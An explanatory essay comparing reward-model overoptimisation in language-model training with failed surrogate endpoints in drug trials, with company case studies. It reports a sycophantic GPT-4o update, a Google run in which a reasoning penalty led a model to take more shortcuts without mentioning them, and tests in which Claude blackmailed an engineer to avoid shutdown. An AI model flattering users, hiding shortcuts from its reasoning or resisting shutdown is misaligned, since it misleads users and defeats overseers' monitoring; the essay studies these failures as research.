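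It is also unclear how much the importance weighting itself contributed. Full weights vary so much that they make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times more likely then gets a weight of at most 1.014, so the refitted reward models learned from almost evenly weighted data.

Huang and colleagues' method also updates the reward model during training without new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the policy's highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. On its own, this can't correct a preference for apologies, because the reward model is learning from its own ranking. When the researchers refitted only the final scoring layer in this way, the win rate on summaries dropped from 75.3 to 66.9 per cent.

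The full method also feeds the policy's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an answer) into the reward model. This raised the win rate on summaries to 81.6 per cent. On a chatbot test, win rates rose from 26.0 to 31.2 per cent for one policy and from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent for another. With random noise in place of the activations, the second policy's win rate was only 26.4 per cent, so the activations seem to carry useful information about the answers. But these figures compare finished policies. Without a gold score tracked through training, they don't show whether the method delays a decline or just makes the reward model more accurate from the start.

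### Fresh labels

New human labels on the current policy's answers address the cause directly, because they supply data where the old comparisons had little. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected gain if a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score rises by β × d × ln k, so four rounds add about 1.4βd, and it takes 16 rounds to double that. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The new labels would also leave in place the kind of random error that makes scores too optimistic.

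Every round requires more work from annotators and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask how to get the most from a single batch of expert labels. They work out which answers a policy would give if it were trained against the uncorrected judge. Experts then label a sample of these answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones. The developers use the labels to correct the judge, and only then train the original model against it.

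In their simple model, 100 different bad answers together make up 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's output. To be 95 per cent sure of labelling all of them, experts would need to read about 760,000 of the starting policy's answers, but only about 1,500 chosen by this method. The model assumes that a label corrects only the exact answer it belongs to. A real judge would generalise from one bad answer to similar ones, so the advantage should be smaller in practice.

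Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Labels chosen this way reduced exploitation of the judge in both tasks, while labels on the starting model's answers did not. The method depends on experts recognising bad answers, so it can't correct errors that they share with the judge.

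## What AI companies have reported from training large models

Companies that train commercial models combine many reward signals and seldom repeat a run with one removed. This makes the cause of a failure harder to identify than in the experiments, but the companies' reports describe systems that people use. OpenAI has explained a failure that reached the public, Google has described one in a small training run, and Anthropic has published experiments on training meant to fix a fault in its released models.

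### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Better answers should get better ratings, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can earn better ratings by being agreeable. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's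 sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users who rate advice right after reading it don't yet know whether it was good.

The primary reward signal in the older mix had limited sycophancy. OpenAI believes the ratings and several other changes together weakened that signal's influence, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

For example, suppose a flattering answer initially scores 0.4 points lower than an equally good plain one. Three changes are then made, each of which raises the flattering answer's score by 0.15. After any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.25 points lower and training discourages flattery, but after all three it scores 0.05 points higher and training makes flattery more common.

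OpenAI did check the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality) | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were not aimed at this problem |
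| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, which are close to what the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well on all three. Using PSA to check whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer would be a similar mistake, since finasteride lowers PSA even in men without cancer.

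That left the expert testers' unease as the only warning. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give a vague doubt in future.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when measured results look good. The tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but only letting qualitative concerns block a launch helps with failures that nobody has thought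 to test for.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report training the same update without the ratings and comparing the two models, which would be the obvious test, and it gives no figure for how much sycophancy increased. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings are a plausible main cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

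In this case the developers changed the reward, and a behaviour that the old mix had discouraged began to increase it. This also differs somewhat from the failure shown in the overoptimisation curves, where the reward stays the same and the policy moves too far.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check for shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them, although taking fewer would also have left it fewer to mention.

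Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google could see this difference between the reasoning and the solutions because it examined both.

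If we assume that 26 per cent more of those features means 26 per cent more shortcuts, the figures work out like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The language also fell much more than the number of mentioned shortcuts does in this table, so the model may have described those shortcuts more briefly or vaguely.

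Correcting for unmentioned shortcuts is harder than doubling a PSA reading for a man on finasteride, because the right correction changed during training. At the start, an analyst could estimate the total by dividing the number of mentioned shortcuts by 0.888. At the end, the same calculation gives 90, but the table shows 126. The analyst would need another way to detect shortcuts to find the new correction.

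Google had a partial control, a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison covers only mentions, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect in full-scale training could be larger or smaller.

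Dragan and Popa use the finding to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a rule can be hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of written reasoning to the reward function and had gone unnoticed for a long time across several models. The exposure alone doesn't show that those models learned to leave things out of their reasoning.

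### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 did badly on one of the company's tests. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can achieve a goal by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The score is how often the model misbehaves. A low rate is supposed to mean that the model would also behave well in other difficult situations.

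*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of lowering that rate. The researchers first tried the obvious one, training on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, but training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then generated responses under extra instructions, which they removed before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on them lowered the rate much more.

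The last approach used "difficult advice" data, in which a user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma and asks the model what to do.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model resists | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, better responses | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 | about 1% |
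| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The rates are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.)

The last two models look equally good on this test alone. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that the researchers had held out from training. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. If the researchers had seen only the test score, their only reason to prefer the advice data would have been its smaller size.

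A similar pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training. These models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Two models can get the same score on a test but behave differently outside it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of dilemmas, whether or not they are in the test. One kind of training teaches it to recognise nine-tenths of the test's dilemmas and behave well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour falls to 2 per cent on the test but stays at 20 per cent elsewhere. Another kind makes it a tenth as likely to misbehave in any dilemma, so both rates fall to 2 per cent. The two resulting models get the same test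 score, although the first is ten times as likely as the second to misbehave in a new situation.

A low rate of misbehaviour on such dilemmas was more informative before models were trained on them, because a model that had never seen one had to rely on habits it would probably also apply elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider direct training risky for this kind of problem, since it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular trick, where the training cases cover nearly the whole problem and a better score reflects a real improvement.

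Training data that looks different from the test isn't enough to make the improvement carry over. The last step in making the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the test rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. They suspect that the rewritten answers work because they teach ethical reasoning as well as the right conclusion. The results fit that explanation, but rewriting may also have changed the answers in other ways.

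Some training that looked even less like the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on test-like transcripts chosen using the researchers' own reward model worked worse than training on those chosen by a language model that checked whether Claude had resisted. The researchers think the reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in these dilemmas. Claude 4's safety training may have had a similar gap. It consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but in the test the model acts on its own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat training substantially reduced misbehaviour,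 even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks.

The meaning of a score can also depend on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer who knows exactly which examples raised a score therefore still has to test the model in other situations.

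These comparisons are much better controlled than any the GPT-4o episode allows, but they have weaknesses too. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets, and the one with the best test score may owe some of its lead to luck, so the audit results deserve more weight than the test scores. But the audits are also automated, and can find only the kinds of misbehaviour they test for. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which are now old models.

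### How often this happens

The GPT-4o update shows that a model can pass a large company's usual checks and still have learned the wrong way to score well, but it is very weak evidence of how common this is. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the other four were fine, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. Some of the other four may also have failed, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy during that time.

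Combining reports from several companies wouldn't give a better estimate, because the companies choose what to publish. OpenAI was explaining a failure that its users had already seen, while Google and Anthropic published findings that support the methods they now use. Companies may never disclose an embarrassing failure that outsiders didn't see, and they rarely write a report about a training run in which nothing went wrong. A company also needs a second measure to discover that the first was misleading. Without the held-out audits, Anthropic could have reported the training on test-like dilemmas as a success.

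## How far the two kinds of failure are alike

In both the drug trials and the company reports, a measurement improved in a way that earlier checks of it hadn't covered, but the outcome didn't improve. If the failures are alike in other ways too, AI developers could borrow methods that medicine has tested for decades; otherwise, those methods may guard against the wrong problem.

### Matching the terms

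| Clinical trials | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Marker | Proxy score |
| Drug | Update to the policy |
| Drug class | Region of the training data (a kind of answer that the comparisons cover) |
| Association across individual patients | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
| Trial-level association | How well gains in the proxy score predict gains in the gold score, across many policies |
| Outcome trial | Fresh human judgement of the new policy's answers |

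Several papers have drawn the comparison. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) cites Fleming and DeMets and warns that the surrogate paradox can occur when a language model grades answers. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies scores for how an AI agent works through a task, and calls them surrogates "in exactly this sense". *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) shows that methods for combining a few true outcomes with many machine predictions have the same mathematical form as older methods for surrogate outcomes. These papers all concern evaluation or estimation, and none follows a policy while it is being trained against the score.

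Two rows of the table fit poorly. LDL particles damage artery walls, so removing them can itself help a patient, but adding two points to an answer's score does nothing for the reader. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat a judge's score as a second measurement of the answer, alongside the human one, rather than as a step toward a good outcome. A closer counterpart to LDL would be a feature of the answer, such as its length or number of correct facts. The reward model would then be a formula that combines many markers into one forecast.

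In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) combine several short-term measurements into a single surrogate endpoint. They have to assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through these measurements and that the earlier relation between the measurements and the outcome still holds. Developers who train a policy against a reward model rely on much the same assumptions, usually without stating them.

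The analogy between a drug class and a region of training data is also weak. Pharmacologists define a class by how its drugs work, whereas a region of training data contains answers that look alike but may have received their scores for different reasons.

### The worked example with a reward model

In the earlier example, a drug improved its marker by 20 points without reducing the upstream cause of the disease, and patients ended up 1 point worse off. The same numbers could describe a reward model that has learned to reward length.

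Suppose the starting policy's answers contain between 5 and 40 sentences, and each sentence gives one relevant fact. People rate an answer 0.5 points higher for each extra sentence, 0.4 for the fact and 0.1 because they like a fuller answer. A reward model that measures only length will give 0.5 points per sentence, and it will predict people's ratings correctly for every held-out answer from this policy.

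Training then produces a policy that adds 20 repetitive sentences to a 10-sentence answer. The score rises by 10 points. Readers' liking for a fuller answer adds 2 points to its value, but their difficulty finding what they need subtracts 3, so the answer is 1 point worse.

Real reward models take the whole answer as input, but that doesn't necessarily protect them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation in which a hidden factor makes answers both better and longer, while people's preferences depend only on quality. Even with an imperfect measure of quality as an input, the reward model gave length a weight of about 0.53. That weight helped it predict preferences, because length carried information about quality that the imperfect measure missed, but it also let a policy raise its score by padding its answers.

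Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found the same pattern in trained models. In three settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers, and a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. Some of the extra length may have been useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which are naturally longer. A developer who removed length from the reward altogether might therefore overcorrect.

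### Padded answers and overlong answers

Suppose also that answers longer than 40 sentences overwhelm readers, so each sentence past the 40th lowers the score by 0.3 points, even if it contains a new fact. The starting policy never wrote answers that long, so the training data could not have revealed this.

| What the policy adds to a 10-sentence answer | Final length | Predicted gain | True gain |
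|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences, each with a new fact | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 sentences of repetition | 30 | 10 | −1 |
| 90 sentences, each with a new fact | 100 | 45 | −3 |

The two failures have different causes, though people often describe both as leaving the training distribution. The 100-sentence answer is longer than any answer in the reward model's training data. The padded answer has an ordinary length and score, and differs from ordinary answers only in what produced them.

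Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for image classifiers in *OoD-Bench*. In *diversity shift*, the new data contain features that never appeared in training. In *correlation shift*, the features are familiar but their relation to the right answer has changed. For example, one of their datasets has handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour is correlated with the digit in training, but the correlation is reversed in testing, so a classifier that learned to use colour fails on digits and colours it has seen many times. Most of the special training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one kind of shift.

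The remedies differ for reward models as well. A limit of 40 sentences would prevent overlong answers but not padding within the limit. To stop rewarding padding, the developer needs ratings of padded answers and a reward model that can distinguish repetition from new facts.

A good objection to this distinction is that whether a case counts as unfamiliar depends on what someone measures. Anyone who reads the padded answer can see that it is unusual, because the starting policy never spread 10 facts over 30 sentences, but it looks familiar if only its length is measured. Sodium fluoride likewise produced bone that looked dense on a scan but had abnormal crystals.

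Here reward models have an advantage. As Ji and colleagues note, a prediction adds no information to its inputs. A reward model has the whole answer as input, so with enough of the right labels it could learn to recognise padding. A bone density scan doesn't show whether crystals are brittle, so researchers would need a different test however many scans they collected. Reward models lose this advantage when the text doesn't contain the evidence, for example when an answer gives a plausible but wrong figure.

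### Which kind of failure the drugs resemble

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four types:

- **Regressional:** choosing high scores also selects for random error.
- **Extremal:** choosing high scores leads to conditions where the old relation no longer holds.
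- **Causal:** someone changes the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything.
- **Adversarial:** another party with its own goals exploits the measure.

Overlong answers are an extremal failure and padding is a causal one. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to explain most of the decline in their gold scores, and causal failure only to shrink the gains, as random error does. A causal failure turns a gain into a loss only if there is some further harm. In the worked example, padding would still be worth 2 points if it didn't also make the answer harder to use.

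The medical failures are mostly causal. In ESPRIT, interleukin-2 raised the CD4 count by only about a quarter, to levels common in people with well-controlled HIV. Evacetrapib raised HDL to unusual levels, but its lack of benefit can be explained without an extremal failure, because the CETP variants in Chinese adults raised HDL only slightly and also brought no benefit.

The Epogen failure looks more causal than extremal, even though the only change was a higher dose of a familiar drug. Among patients on the high dose, those with a higher haematocrit still did better, so the harm seems to have come from the extra drug and not from the high haematocrit itself. But sicker patients may have responded less to the drug, which could also explain this pattern.

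Fluoride's failure may have come partly from too high a dose, since a lower, slow-release dose did prevent spinal fractures. But fluoride also raised bone density by a different process from the one in the trials that supported density as a marker.

Some reward model failures resemble surrogate endpoint failures closely enough for medicine to be a useful guide. The robot that opened the wrong drawer was already doing so in 14 per cent of attempts before training, so training didn't introduce the behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery was a familiar way to please users. Other failures, such as the scientific answers that ended as empty templates running to the length limit, have no good medical counterpart. These failures probably account for much of the decline in the best-known overoptimisation curves.

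### The case that the comparison is only loose

A sceptic can accept all this and still find the comparison unhelpful. Goodhart's law also applies to school tests, economic statistics and citation counts. On this view, drugs are just one more example, and the differences between a drug and a policy matter more than their similarities.

The most important difference is that training a language model selects for a high score much more strongly than drug development selects for an effect on a marker. Companies choose drugs partly by their effect on markers, but they measure most markers in patients for only a few candidates. Suppose a company tests five compounds in people and continues with the one that lowers LDL the most. This is like best-of-5 sampling from a language model, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats from the original model. Hundreds of training steps can move a policy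 much further, and each step makes whatever earned a high score more common. A flaw in a reward model is therefore likely to cause trouble more often than a similar flaw in a marker.

A regulator that approves drugs for lowering LDL still gives companies a reason to pursue any biological step that lowers it, even if everyone involved is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", named after a story about people who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In their version, someone rewards an agent for a metric, and the agent raises it by changing a cause that had been constant or that nobody had observed. Sacubitril similarly changed BNP by blocking the enzyme that breaks it down, though it moved the marker in the unfavourable direction.

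Policies also face trade-offs that drugs mostly don't. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which a fixed budget limits how much we can have of everything. Suppose we value happiness and beauty equally but maximise only happiness. In Neth's example, if we start with 3 units of each, we end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If we start with 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. A policy has such a budget because an answer can include only so much before readers lose patience. A policy that already balances several qualities well therefore has more to lose than a poor one. Harm from a drug usually comes from separate biological effects, so a company can't predict it by asking what was sacrificed to improve the marker.

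**The final check is also weaker for reward models.** Medical researchers can eventually count deaths and fractures, whereas reward models are checked against fresh human judgement, which is itself a measurement and sometimes a poor one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Averaging more ratings would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't remove errors that people share.

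Approval also differs from benefit, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of answers earned a perfect satisfaction rating after RLHF, 48 per cent more than before, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. A developer who used satisfaction as the gold score would have seen only an improvement. For ordinary chatbot answers, a new human rating is therefore more like a second surrogate endpoint than an outcome trial.

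The difference is smaller for some tasks. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Clinical endpoints can also involve judgement, because doctors decide when to perform the heart procedures that many trials count as outcomes.

**Reward model developers can correct their mistakes much faster than drug developers can.** An outcome trial such as Lp(a)HORIZON takes years, while a reward model developer can collect new labels in days, although repeated rounds are expensive.

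Speed also doesn't help if people label the wrong answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by training against a corrected judge. The limit is proportional to the judge's remaining error on the labelled kinds of answer, multiplied by a coverage factor. If a relevant policy gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the labelling process would select it, the factor is at least 1,000. The limit can therefore be large even when the error on the labelled answers is small.

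Training is fast enough that researchers with a gold score they trust could train hundreds of policies against different reward models and count the failures, which nobody can do with new drug classes.

Companies usually know a drug's mechanism, such as blocking CETP, before the first patient takes it, so a regulator can ask for more evidence. Knowing the mechanism doesn't reveal every effect, and nobody inferred torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone from it, but it does show that the old trials may not apply. By contrast, a policy can switch from adding facts to adding padding halfway through training without anyone noticing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that the two curves developers usually watch, the reward and the KL divergence, don't show when quality has started to fall.

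These differences rule out using medicine's record to estimate how often reward models fail or how far a developer can safely optimise, but they don't remove the problem the two fields share. Medicine also treats interventions, not individual patients, as the unit of validation, which the adage doesn't cover. By that standard, a reward model with excellent accuracy on 10,000 comparisons from one policy is like a marker supported by one very large trial.

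### What developers can borrow

The FDA lists mechanisms beside markers, and developers could similarly record how a score was raised as well as by how much. In the worked example, counting facts would show that none of the 10-point gain came from new information. Yan and colleagues found such counts useful for predicting whether AI agents that write software tests had succeeded. They measured the chance that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure. When the prediction otherwise used only the visible result and the cost, adding scores from their largest judge raised this chance by 5 percentage points. When it also used eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, the judge added only 2 points. Developers should keep these counts out of the reward, or the policy may learn to read files it doesn't need.

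Bone density became more credible as a surrogate endpoint because its results broadly agreed across seven kinds of drug. A developer could similarly validate a reward model by comparing policies that raised its score through different methods, including best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and checking whether the gold score rose by a similar amount in each.

Developers can also run an experiment on text that is rarely possible in medicine. They can take 1,000 answers, add 20 sentences of repetition to each, and ask people to rate both versions. Using the worked example's numbers, the proxy score would rise by 10 points and the human rating would fall by 1, before any training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a related approach, in which researchers assign answer formats at random, independently of content. Such experiments test only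 changes that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace the comparison between trained policies.

The last lesson is to keep an outcome measure outside the optimisation. Including true answers in training can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the model's accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, and supplying true answers for 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse. But answers used in training can't also serve as an independent check. Yan and colleagues hid their final outcome from both the agent and the judge. When they gave the judge the result of the visible test, its apparent ability to predict the hidden outcome rose by 10 percentage points, although the agent's work hadn't changed.

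The outside check also has to be large enough. Landesberg and Narayan converted a cheap judge's scores into predictions of a trusted judge's labels, then used a small labelled sample from each new policy to test whether the average error was still zero. The trusted judge was GPT-5, so they weren't testing the predictions against human labels. Three policies passed, but the test detected that the predictions for a deliberately unhelpful policy were too high by 0.31.

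Tests can miss less obvious failures in both surrogates and reward models. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* analyses a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers in which estimates based on a surrogate were off by about 25 per cent. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time, yet a diagnostic test flagged the problem in just 11 per cent of runs. If a reward model's individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, a sample of 250 labelled answers would easily reveal an average error of 0.31 but would miss one of 0.02 about three times in four. Catching the smaller error four times in five would take roughly 1,200 labels for every policy.
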